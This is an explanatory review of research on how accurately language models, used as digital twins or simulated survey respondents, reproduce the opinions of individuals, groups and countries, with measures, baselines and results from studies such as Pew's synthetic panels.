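# How well language models understand what different people think and want, and how they can be taught about individuals

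## What it means for a language model to know a person, and how that is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of human writing. People ask these programs for advice and have them draft letters and code. Market researchers and social scientists also use them in place of survey respondents, to estimate how a given person or public would answer. People differ in what they believe and want, so each use depends on how well the output fits the people concerned.

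Researchers mostly study that fit through a model's outputs. They collect people's real answers or choices, have the model produce its own version, and compare the two. In this sense, a model "knows" a person to the extent that its output changes in the right way when the person changes. A model that gives everyone the same sensible answer may be accurate on average without knowing any of them in this sense.

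Developers make such a program in two stages. They first train it to continue text from books, websites and other sources. The result is a base model, which will continue a sermon, a forum quarrel or an interview in whatever voice the opening suggests. In the second stage, called post-training, they train the base model further on example answers and on ratings that people or other programs give its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. A prompt is the text a model receives before it replies, and it affects only that exchange. Fine-tuning is extra training on a chosen set of examples, and it changes the model for every later use.

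Researchers usually make a model answer as a particular person by putting a persona, or description of a person, in the prompt. A persona may contain five demographic facts or much more. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put each participant's answers to more than 500 survey questions in the prompt. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and used the transcripts, which average about 6,500 words. A model that answers as one real person, using a persona that describes them, is called a digital twin.

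### Whose views, and for what purpose

A model can be right about the distribution of views in a population, about the views of a group within it, or about the views of one individual. Being right about the population does not make a model right about individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows this by randomly reassigning a model's predictions for one survey question among the respondents. The average and spread of the predictions stay the same, so a researcher who wants only the population's distribution of views loses nothing, but the predictions are no longer matched to the people they were made for. Shuffling only within groups, such as women over sixty, would also preserve each group's distribution, but it would still erase whatever the model had got right about how individuals in the group differ.

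A model can also get the national figure right while getting the figures for groups wrong. If it portrays liberals as too liberal and conservatives as too conservative by the same amount, and the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel in the national figure.

In a study by Park and colleagues, the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, matched the participants' overall distribution of answers better than digital twins did, but it predicted individual participants' answers less well. The comparison used 132 questions that both the study and the survey had asked. The twins ran on Claude Opus 5.5, with interviews and survey answers in the prompt. To reproduce the participants' distribution, one would have to move on average 7.1% of the General Social Survey's answers to other options, compared with 10.6% of the twins' answers. But the twins matched 71.8%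 of individual participants' answers, while the General Social Survey's most common answer to each question matched 56.3%.

How a model should answer also depends on whether its user wants to predict what a person would say or to give that person what they want. An accurate prediction has to reproduce the person's mistakes. When Peng and colleagues asked questions with objectively correct answers, for example about fees and surcharges, their digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge that the human participants lacked. Those answers failed as predictions, but a shopper who asked an assistant about a surcharge would want the correct answer.

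A model can also predict what a person will do without knowing what kind of help they want. Correctly predicting that someone will put off seeing a doctor, for example, does not settle what advice they would find useful, or how long and how technical the reply should be. Many requests, such as a request for a train time, have an answer that suits nearly everyone, so an assistant can serve a person well while knowing little about their opinions. Researchers can check a prediction against the person's own answer to the same question, but to check whether an assistant gives people what they want, they need people's judgements of the replies, usually a choice between two of them.

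### The measures in common use

The simplest measure is the average error, the mean distance between the predictions and the real answers. To calculate accuracy, Peng and colleagues divide that distance by the length of the answer scale and subtract the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one step out of six and the accuracy is 0.833. When the options have no order, as with religious affiliation, researchers calculate the share of exact matches instead.

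Guesses made without any information about a person score well above zero on both measures. Random answers scored 0.629 on the outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested. If people's answers were spread evenly across a scale, a program that always gave the midpoint would score 0.75. For exact matches, Park and colleagues used 150 questions from the General Social Survey and matched 35% of answers by random guessing and 59.3% by giving everyone the sample's most common answer. An accuracy of 75% therefore means little without the score that a predictor with no information about the person would get on the same questions.

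Correlation measures whether high predictions go with high answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Researchers can compute it in two ways from a table of answers with a row for each person and a column for each question. Along a row, they compare one person's answers to many questions with the predictions for those questions, and a high value means that the predictions reflect which questions this person rates higher. Down a column, they compare many people's answers to one question with the predictions for those people, and a high value means that the predictions reflect who rates the question higher.

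The same predictions can give very different correlations within each person and across people. With interview transcripts in the prompt, Park and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 twins reached an average correlation of 0.83 across the five personality traits of each person, but only 0.56 across people on each trait. For choices in five games played for real money, the correlations were 0.48 across games and 0.11 across people. Park and colleagues note that the correlation across games largely reflects predicting which games draw larger sums. Peng and colleagues compute their correlations across people because social scientists more often want to know who will vote for a candidate or buy a product.

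Correlation across people can improve while the average error stays the same. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic facts predicts 3 for both, while a model given the full persona predicts 3 and 5. Both models are one point off for each person, but the second puts the two people in the right order. Something similar happened with GPT-4.1 on one of their real outcomes, where replacing the demographic persona with the full one raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

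Correlation across people also has limits. Adding 20 points to every prediction leaves it unchanged, so it does not show whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. It is undefined when the model gives everyone the same answer, and Peng and colleagues record a zero in those cases. It can also be above zero when the model knows nothing about the person. In their study, some participants saw different versions of a question and the predictions varied with the version, so even prompts with no personal information reached an average correlation of 0.080.

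The ratio of standard deviations compares how much simulated people's answers vary with how much real people's do. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average, and the ratio divides the model's by the human one. It is 1 when simulated people differ as much as real people do, and below 1 when they differ less, which is called under-dispersion. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports this ratio separately because simulated respondents most often fail by using a narrower band of the scale than people use, and a general measure of distance between two distributions reflects that only indirectly. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) likewise reports the ratio alongside accuracy and correlation across people.

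Whether a ratio below 1 is a fault depends on what the predictions are for. Part of any answer is momentary and unpredictable, so even ideal predictions of individuals' answers would vary less than the answers themselves. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program, without a language model, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Its predictions had 0.85 of the human spread, and those of the Claude Opus 5.5 twins given interviews, survey answers or both had 0.83 to 0.87. For twins given only demographic facts, the ratio fell to 0.70, well below what good forecasting requires. But if simulated answers are meant to represent the distribution of a population's answers, even 0.85 is a distortion, because it makes extreme views look rarer than they are.

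A population's answers to different questions are also related, which no single question can show. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a 2026 paper on models aligned to demographic groups, gives the example that people who stress the importance of family may also stress respect for authority. A simulated population should reproduce these correlations at their real strength, and the usual test compares the full set of correlations between questions in the human and simulated data. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) applied a measure of this kind to the World Values Survey, using four older open models (Llama 3, Mistral 2, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5). It found that scoring each question separately could overstate how well the models agreed with the public, and that the choice of measure alone could change the conclusion.

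Finally, people do not always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues asked participants the General Social Survey questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of their answers stayed the same. Many studies divide a model's accuracy by their participants' retest consistency. The interview-based twins matched 69.4% of answers, which gives a score of 0.88. The division is reasonable, since nobody should expect a model to foresee a change of mood, but the baseline is still high. Always predicting the sample's most common answer matches 59.3% of answers, which gives a score of 0.75.

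Agreement also depends on the time between the two occasions. Over a long interval people change their minds, so agreement understates how reliable each answer was at the time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) makes this point about its own human benchmarks, one of which spans two years. Over a short interval people may remember their earlier answers, which can raise agreement. Park and colleagues found an average two-week correlation of 0.81 on 131 questions for which earlier panel research had estimated a reliability of 0.73, and they consider memory or the online format a likely reason for the higher figure.

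### Splitting an answer into its parts

The measures disagree because an answer mixes several things. Ahn and colleagues separate them. Put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Then

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. A person's deviation is their answer minus the item mean. The person signal is the stable part of their average deviation over all questions, which arises because some people generally mark higher numbers than others. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of the deviation that is specific to that person and that question. For example, someone may favour a carbon tax more than most people do and a sugar tax less. Noise is the part of the deviation that would change if the person were asked again.

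We can illustrate this with two people, A and B, and two questions, ignoring noise for now. On question 1, A answers 80 and B answers 40. On question 2, both answer 40. The item means are 60 for question 1 and 40 for question 2.

| | Answer | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, question 1 | 80 | 60 | +10 | +10 |
| A, question 2 | 40 | 40 | +10 | −10 |
| B, question 1 | 40 | 60 | −10 | −10 |
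| B, question 2 | 40 | 40 | −10 | +10 |

A's deviations are +20 on question 1 and 0 on question 2. They average +10, which is A's person signal. Subtracting it from each deviation leaves a person-by-item signal of +10 on question 1 and −10 on question 2. B's values are the same with the signs reversed.

Predicting the item mean for everyone gives an error of 20 points for each person on question 1 and zero on question 2, or 10 points on average. This scores 90 out of 100, even though the prediction does not distinguish A from B.

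A second predictor that used each person's exact person signal would predict 70 and 50 for A, and 50 and 30 for B. It would be 10 points off on all four answers and would also score 90, even though it uses correct information about both people. Squaring the errors before averaging them would distinguish the two predictors, giving 200 for the item mean and 100 for the predictor with the person signal. The measure that Ahn and colleagues propose would also distinguish them. It subtracts the human item mean from both the answers and the predictions, correlates the resulting deviations across all pairs of person and question, and squares the correlation. In the example, the item mean's predictions all become zero after the subtraction, so there is nothing to correlate. The predictor with the person signal scores 0.5, because the person signal makes up half of the variance in the answers' deviations.

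The decomposition also explains why a correlation across questions can be high even when a model has no information about the person. A's answers fall from 80 to 40 between the two questions and the item means fall from 60 to 40, so the correlation between them is 1. (Two questions almost always give 1 or −1, but the reason holds for longer surveys.) Most people support some policies far more than others, so if a model has learned which policies are popular, its predictions will rise and fall with almost anyone's answers. Computing the correlation across people on one question removes this advantage, because the item mean is the same for everyone.

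If each person answers a question only once, we can't tell a settled conviction from a passing whim. Suppose A answers 80 to question 1 in May and 70 in June, and the item mean is 60 both times. A's deviation from the mean falls from +20 to +10. One such pair proves little, but with thousands of pairs we can estimate how much of the variation is stable, because the stable part recurs on both occasions and noise, by assumption, does not. The correlation between the first and second sets of deviations then equals the share of their variance that is stable. Averaging each person's stable deviations over all questions gives the person signal, and the rest of the stable part is the person-by-item signal. Ahn and colleagues could do this with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered 88 questions a second time, after a median of about four weeks.

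This sets a retest ceiling for predictions of the deviations. If the correlation between the two occasions is 0.6, then 60% of the variance is stable, and a perfect prediction of the stable part would explain that 60%. The person's own earlier answer would explain only 36% (0.6 squared), because it is also noisy. Matching the accuracy of that earlier answer is therefore a demanding standard, but higher scores are possible. The calculation assumes that noise is unrelated between occasions. If people remember their first answers, some noise repeats and is counted as stable signal.

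Part of how a person differs from the general average is shared with others of the same age, party or region, and a model can predict that part from group membership alone. To measure what knowing the individual adds, Peng and colleagues run the same model with no persona, with 14 demographic facts, and with the full record.

The item mean is a fair check on claims about individuals, because a score that can be matched by predicting the same answer for everyone is no evidence that a model tells people apart. It is an unfair baseline for studies of averages, because computing it requires other people's answers to the same question, and a researcher who had those might not need a simulation. If nobody has yet asked the question, a model that comes close to the item mean is useful.

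### What published studies have tested

Few studies have made that check. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, all from 2023 or later, on language models as substitutes for human respondents. Of these, 52 were empirical papers that used simulated answers and favoured doing so. The reviewers classed each of the 52 by the most demanding comparison it made. Thirty-five tested only item means, and eleven tested distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. All six reported an average error or rate of agreement, and none reported the item-mean baseline, which does well on such measures.

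The count leaves out 16 papers that the reviewers classed as critical of the practice, including the one by Peng and colleagues, which does report correlations across people. A paper that predicted one answer per person could not qualify for the top class, however closely its predictions matched individuals. The reviewers added some papers by hand, and they do not claim that the pool represents the whole field.

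Of the six papers, the one by Jia and colleagues left such baselines out on purpose, arguing that they require the human answers that a simulation is supposed to do without. For another, by Park and colleagues, the review cites the first version, from 2024, and the current version does report the score of the sample's most common answer. Even so, most of the published evidence for simulated respondents consists of scores that a prediction with no knowledge of the person could have reached. Ahn and colleagues made the missing comparison on four public datasets, and the item mean scored higher than the model on all four.

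## How well models reproduce the opinions of countries and groups in surveys

Opinion surveys record the answers of thousands of people, along with each person's age, party, religion or country. Researchers use them to test models in two ways. Some ask a model survey questions without giving it a persona and see whose answers are most like the model's, which matters to anyone who takes an assistant's default view as neutral. Others ask the model to answer as a particular kind of person and check whether its answers match those of the people described, as they would need to in a simulated survey.

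### The first simulated samples

The use of language models as stand-ins for survey samples goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and had GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, predict how each person had voted. The correlation between predicted and reported votes was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, so it can't have contained the 2020 result. Attitudes and characteristics were also about as strongly related to one another in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

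Votes are easy to predict, however, because an American's party and ideology nearly determine them, and the descriptions could include both. The predictions failed for pure independents, who lean towards neither party. GPT-3 had learned how people with a partisan identity tend to vote, which does not help predict the vote of someone without one.

Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), whose work *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises, found a similar result for opinions about COVID-19 policies. They had GPT-3 predict how Republicans and Democrats would differ, and it reproduced the observed partisan differences in 84% of cases. The model could not have memorised polls on these policies, because its training text ended before the pandemic began.

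Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, widened the test from votes to 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. They took the questions, and the answers of 60 demographic groups, from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and called the dataset OpinionQA. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recording the probability each model gave to every answer option. Their score resembles the accuracy measure Peng and colleagues use, but it compares whole distributions, based on how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's.

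Without a persona in the prompt, every model was further from the American public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Base models came closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The most recent of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

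Santurkar and colleagues then added personas for 22 groups, using 500 especially contentious questions. They tried three wordings for each persona and kept whichever worked best. Most models' answers moved towards those of the group described, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between well and badly represented groups remained. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Argyle's group, compared versions of six open models with and without post-training to show that the choice of model matters for social scientists.

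*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with those of people in different countries. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which summarises this and related work, the models' answers were closer to Western values and varied less than real people's. Prompts that named a particular group often produced stereotypes.

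Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model, on the American National Election Studies. They gave it the personas of 7,530 real respondents and asked how warmly each felt, from 0 to 100, towards groups such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party. The model's overall average for each group was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups was largely right. But the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, and simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real partisans were.

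Errors of this kind mislead researchers who use simulated answers to plan a survey. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would have to interview to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. They got 33 from the simulated data and nearly ten times as many from the real data. They also estimated how age, race, party and other characteristics relate to people's feelings, since political scientists usually study these relationships. 48% of the estimates from simulated data differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. When they ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, the distribution of answers changed because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

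### The Pew Research Center's simulated panels

These early tests used weak models and personas of a few lines. In September 2026, Pew published a test with much stronger models and much longer personas, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), by Chapekis, Lau and colleagues. Pew has a stake in the answer because its policy is to publish only the views that real people report, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

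Pew built a digital twin for each real member of its survey panel. Pew Research Center put three kinds of information in the prompt:

- a profile with the person's age, race, education, income, county, religious attendance, party, ideology and recent votes, among other facts;
- 71 further answers that the person had given in a 2025 survey of political attitudes, for example on trust in other people and on cuts to Social Security;
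- an "expert reflection", a set of observations about the person that GPT-5.1 wrote in the role of a social scientist.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. Each twin saw the questions and options in the same order as its human counterpart, and took the survey in Spanish if that person had. Pew repeated three 2026 surveys this way, from January (6,700 twins), March (3,398) and April (4,981). It ran the twin versions of the March and April surveys within days of the human interviews, so that events in between would not affect the comparison.

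Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was above 15 points on about 28% of the questions. The March survey, which dealt with world affairs and factual knowledge, had the largest average error, at 14.7 points.

Much of the error came from the twins agreeing with one another more than real people do. On a Pew Research Center question about whether the United States or China gains more from trade between them, 98% of the twins answered China, compared with 42% of American adults. The other adults were split among "the United States", "both equally" and "not sure". All of the twins said China's influence was growing, compared with 62% of people, and 88% said India's was growing, compared with 30%. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys.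 The twins' answers about everyday habits also varied too little. For example, 77% of them had trouble falling asleep on "some days", compared with 36% of people.

Adding up individual guesses can produce this result even if every guess is sensible. China was the most common answer to the trade question, so it was the best single guess for most people, and thousands of such guesses make the simulated public nearly unanimous. Asking a model to estimate the percentages directly avoids this problem, and Pew acknowledges that research has generally found such estimates more accurate. Pew chose twins anyway because they allow the same breakdowns by group as a real survey. The 12-point figure therefore applies to the combined answers of simulated respondents, and a model's direct estimate of national opinion might be more accurate.

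### Where the errors fell

The twins represented some groups worse than others. Pew Research Center found average errors of 16.1 points for Republicans, 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults, 13.6 for Democrats and 11.9 for college graduates, with each party including people who lean towards it. The error for the whole sample was 12.4 points, lower than for either party, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the groups are combined. For example, in Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), the share who thought the United States was doing enough to protect civilians in Iran was 29 points too high among Republican twins and 9 points too low among Democratic twins, but the error for the whole public was only 10 points.

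Many of the group errors exaggerated a real tendency. Among Democratic twins, 86% called the existence of billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45% of actual Democrats. Among Republican twins, 95% had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of actual Republicans. Ethnic stereotypes also appeared. Among real adults, 42% of Hispanic people expected to follow the football World Cup, compared with 25% of everyone else. Among the twins, the shares were 97% and 22%.

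A model's training text ends some months before anyone uses the model, which may explain some of the twins' error but not all of it. The explanation fits the results for President Trump's approval, which fell from 37% in January to 34% in April. The twins gave 46% both times, a level that Pew had last measured in early 2025. They followed Democrats closely but missed the fall among Republicans. However, more than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points, whether or not opinion had changed.

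When Pew Research Center repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1, the average error was 13.3 points, close to the 11.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. But the two models' individual results differed greatly, giving different pictures of public opinion.

| Share giving this answer (%) | Real people | Claude Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
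| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56 | 25 | 57 |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60 | 62 | 48 |
| Approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters) | 65 | 46 | 88 |

GPT-5.1's answers tended towards the ends of scales and Claude Opus 4.6's towards the middle. The two models were also rarely accurate on the same questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions on which at least one of the models came within 5 points, including whether people have a retirement account and whether tariffs will help the country. The list also includes whether immigration officers may cover their faces at work, a question Claude Opus 4.6 missed by 21 points. Without human answers to check against, a researcher would not have known which model was more accurate.

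Both models are more than a generation old, and Pew acknowledges that newer ones could do better. The evidence so far is mixed. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a fast and a slow method of generating respondents for a less studied national population. The fast method was at least as faithful and much cheaper, but both differed meaningfully from the human sample. Park and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 twins came closer to their participants' overall distribution of answers, but decades of published results from the General Social Survey may have helped the model.

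### A test on elections that had not happened

Researchers can ensure that a model is not recalling the answer by having it predict something that has not happened yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) did this for 14 competitive races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulated ones do poorly, but it finalized its forecasts five weeks before the vote.

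Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million combinations of voter characteristics. It had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and current figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated the probability of each persona's vote. Verasight compared the forecast margin between the two parties with preliminary returns, using the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.

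The simulated forecasts missed by 8.3 points and polling averages from the same day by 6.4. The simulation called 9 of the 14 winners and the polls called 10. Both leaned too far towards the Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. Fourteen races are too few to conclude much from a two-point gap, and coming that close to real polls is a respectable result for a method that interviews nobody. Some of the accuracy comes from human data, however, because the simulation had been adjusted to the 2024 results, which reflect how each state tends to vote.

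The simulated voters also reproduced differences between groups fairly well. Verasight found a correlation of 0.79 across subgroups between its simulation and the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation got the direction of most divides right but made them too small, whereas Pew's twins made the divide between the parties too large. Verasight's use of probabilities may explain part of this contrast, since a voter with a 60% chance of voting Republican adds 0.6 of a vote to the Republican total rather than a whole vote. The largest errors were among young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. Argyle and colleagues had also found that GPT-3's predictions failed for people without a party.

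### Comparisons across countries

Most of this work concerns the United States. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey's interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The ten include one Mistral model counted twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings. They gave the models no personas, so the study measures whose views a model's default answers resemble, not whether the model can predict how Bulgarians or Swedes would answer.

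They asked each question 20 times in English and kept the most frequent answer. They scored each respondent's agreement with that answer much as Peng and colleagues score accuracy, but divided the distance by the number of options. They then averaged the scores over the questions that all the models had answered. The overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

Respondents with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs gave answers closer to the models' answers. So did Protestants and people without strong religious beliefs, while Muslims were the furthest of all the social groups. The gap between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their household income was 0.04. The gap between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest, was 0.09, or about half a step on a question with five options. These gaps are modest, but their direction was similar for most of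 the models. On questions about gay rights and gender equality, the models nearly always supported equal rights or declined to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest this may explain the models' distance from religious and traditional respondents.

When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to the same social make-up, the differences between countries hardly changed, so having more graduates or more religious people explains little of why countries differ. Country alone predicted individual scores about as well as 15 social characteristics together, and the two combined predicted them best. A persona that gives only a nationality, or only an age and a level of education, therefore leaves out much of what separates Europeans from a model's default view.

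The overall scores are harder to interpret because the two models that scored highest, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) followed by Mistral Large, both tended to pick the middle of the scale, which scores well on measures of average distance. Wightman and colleagues found that people's use of extreme answers could not explain the main differences between groups, though it may have contributed for these two models.

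Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, used personas and covered far more of the world. They drew on the International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same questionnaires in more than 30 countries on subjects such as religion, work and inequality. They sampled 5,000 people from 481,629 records, put up to 47 facts about each person in the prompt, and counted how often a model picked that person's exact answer. GPT-4o matched 38.5% of answers, and the other models, all older open ones, matched 33% to 39%. Random guessing would match 22%.

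Larger models did slightly better. In the Qwen 2.5 family, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 37.2% with a tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Letting Qwen 3 models reason before answering added less than one percentage point. On religion and inequality, accuracy was lower for respondents in Africa than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania. Wang and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, but not with the harder standard of always choosing each country's most common answer. The comparison includes no current models.

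### How opinions go together

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested how well models reproduce the correlations between opinions. It used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, liberals and people over 30. It compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer like a group: giving it a persona in the prompt, and fine-tuning it on posts from internet forums where members of the group answer questions.

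On single questions, the fine-tuned versions came closer than the personas to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. The paper then calculated, for each pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. It did this for both the real and simulated groups and correlated the two sets of results. The correlation with the human data was 0.16 for the personas and 0.09 for the fine-tuned versions, while two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999. When the paper combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the personas rose to 0.24 and the fine-tuned versions fell to about zero. The fine-tuned versions were therefore worse than the personas at reproducing how opinions go together, though neither did well. Phi-3 Mini is a very small model, and the test looked at differences between group averages, so it provides little evidence about how views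 combine within one person.

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, report a more favourable result for individuals' answers. They used 15 psychological questionnaires that 2,058 people had completed, covering personality, thinking style, values and social attitudes. They put one person's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had a model fill in a different one, for 40 people at a time. If conscientious people tend to score higher on another trait, the simulated scores should show that too. They repeated this for 139 pairs of questionnaires with three open models: Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.8.

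In all three, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73 across the pairs. The models got the direction of the relationship right for 83% to 87% of pairs, though no one had fine-tuned them for the task. The agreement held when Lee and Wang left out the pairs with similar wording, so the models were probably not just repeating phrases from the prompt.

The models were much less accurate about the strength of the relationships, with an average error between 0.19 and 0.32. For more than half of the pairs, the human correlations lay between −0.23 and 0.37, so the errors were often as large as the relationships. Some of this error comes from chance, because the samples had only 40 people. The result could also depend on which questionnaire went into the prompt. The correlation was 0.63 when Qwen 3.8 inferred conscientiousness from empathy and −0.41 when it inferred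 empathy from conscientiousness, even though the two must be equal for real people. The latest of three successive Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures.

These results help explain why Argyle and colleagues found a close match in how attitudes go together, while Bisbee and colleagues found many wrong estimates. A model can correctly show that conservatives are cooler towards liberals, or that two traits usually go together, but get the strength of the relationship wrong. Researchers can therefore use a model for ideas about which relationships to look for, but not for publishable estimates of their size.

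### What survey answers leave out

Even a model that reproduced every survey perfectly would capture only part of what people care about. Survey organisers choose the questions and the possible answers, so the results show which option people prefer but not whether they would have thought of the subject themselves. Two people may both say they are "very worried" about climate change, yet one would want an assistant to mention emissions when helping to plan a holiday and the other would find that annoying. Wightman and colleagues call multiple-choice answers an imperfect substitute for values. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a model's agreement with people on such questions carries over to the longer, freer text that people usually want from it.

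Lee and Wang's models were much worse at identifying which individuals had more of a trait than at reproducing the relationships between traits. When the models had one questionnaire to work from, the average correlation between people's simulated and real scores on another was only 0.15 to 0.21. The correlation was negative for 22 to 28 of the 139 pairs, depending on the model.

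## How well models predict the answers of specific people

Lee and Wang's models worked from a single questionnaire. Other researchers have given a model hours of material about each person and compared its predictions with that person's answers. They reached different conclusions about how well the models do, largely because they asked about different things and scored the predictions differently.

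### Twins built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the first version of Park and colleagues' study, reported that twins built from interviews reproduced people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o and compares several kinds of information about the same people.

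An AI interviewed each participant by voice, following the script of an existing interview study, the American Voices Project, and adding its own follow-up questions. For example, it asked people to tell the story of their lives and to say whether they or anyone close to them had ever been arrested. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

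The twins differed only in the information about the person in the prompt. Park and colleagues left out each participant's answer to the survey question being predicted.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched (%) |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| A short paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3 |
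| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Demographic facts barely improved predictions over always guessing the most common answer. On a scale where that guess scores 0 and people's own consistency scores 100, the demographic twins score 5, the interview twins 50 and the twins with both sources 67. The twins look less accurate on this scale than on the one behind the original 85%, but the scores still show that the model had learned a good deal about individuals.

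A survey was as useful as a two-hour interview, though the interviews helped more with questions about work, background and religion, and the survey answers helped more with attitudes. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since the twins still matched 67.1% of answers after Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript. The twins matched 68.7% when given a bullet-point summary instead of the transcript, so they relied mostly on the facts people reported rather than how people spoke.

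Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not see the data behind the first version or judge how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions. Someone who tells an interviewer that she goes to church every week has already answered a survey question about church attendance. Park and colleagues have since checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions for similar wording and dropped 27 survey questions. They estimate that the transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Other researchers can now apply for access to the survey answers and predictions, but not the transcripts. Three of the study's researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people,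 and a fourth holds shares in it.

Knowing more about a person improved predictions of their personality traits but not of their choices in the games, such as how much money they would share with a stranger. On traits, scored from 1 to 5, predicting the sample average for everyone gave an average error of 0.65. Demographic twins did no better, while twins built from two-hour interviews and survey answers cut the error to 0.47. When people were retested, their own scores differed by an average of 0.30. In the games, scored from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 for the sample average and 0.29 for the best-informed twins.

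### The same people, new questions

Because Park and colleagues' interviews are not openly available, most later work relies on a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Toubia and colleagues surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, totalling about two and a half hours per person. The 500 questions cover demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They also include 48 questions from classic experiments on errors of judgement and 40 on whether the person would buy a product at a given price. Toubia and colleagues left the answers to these 88 questions out of the prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them. They also asked people the same 88 questions again in the final round.

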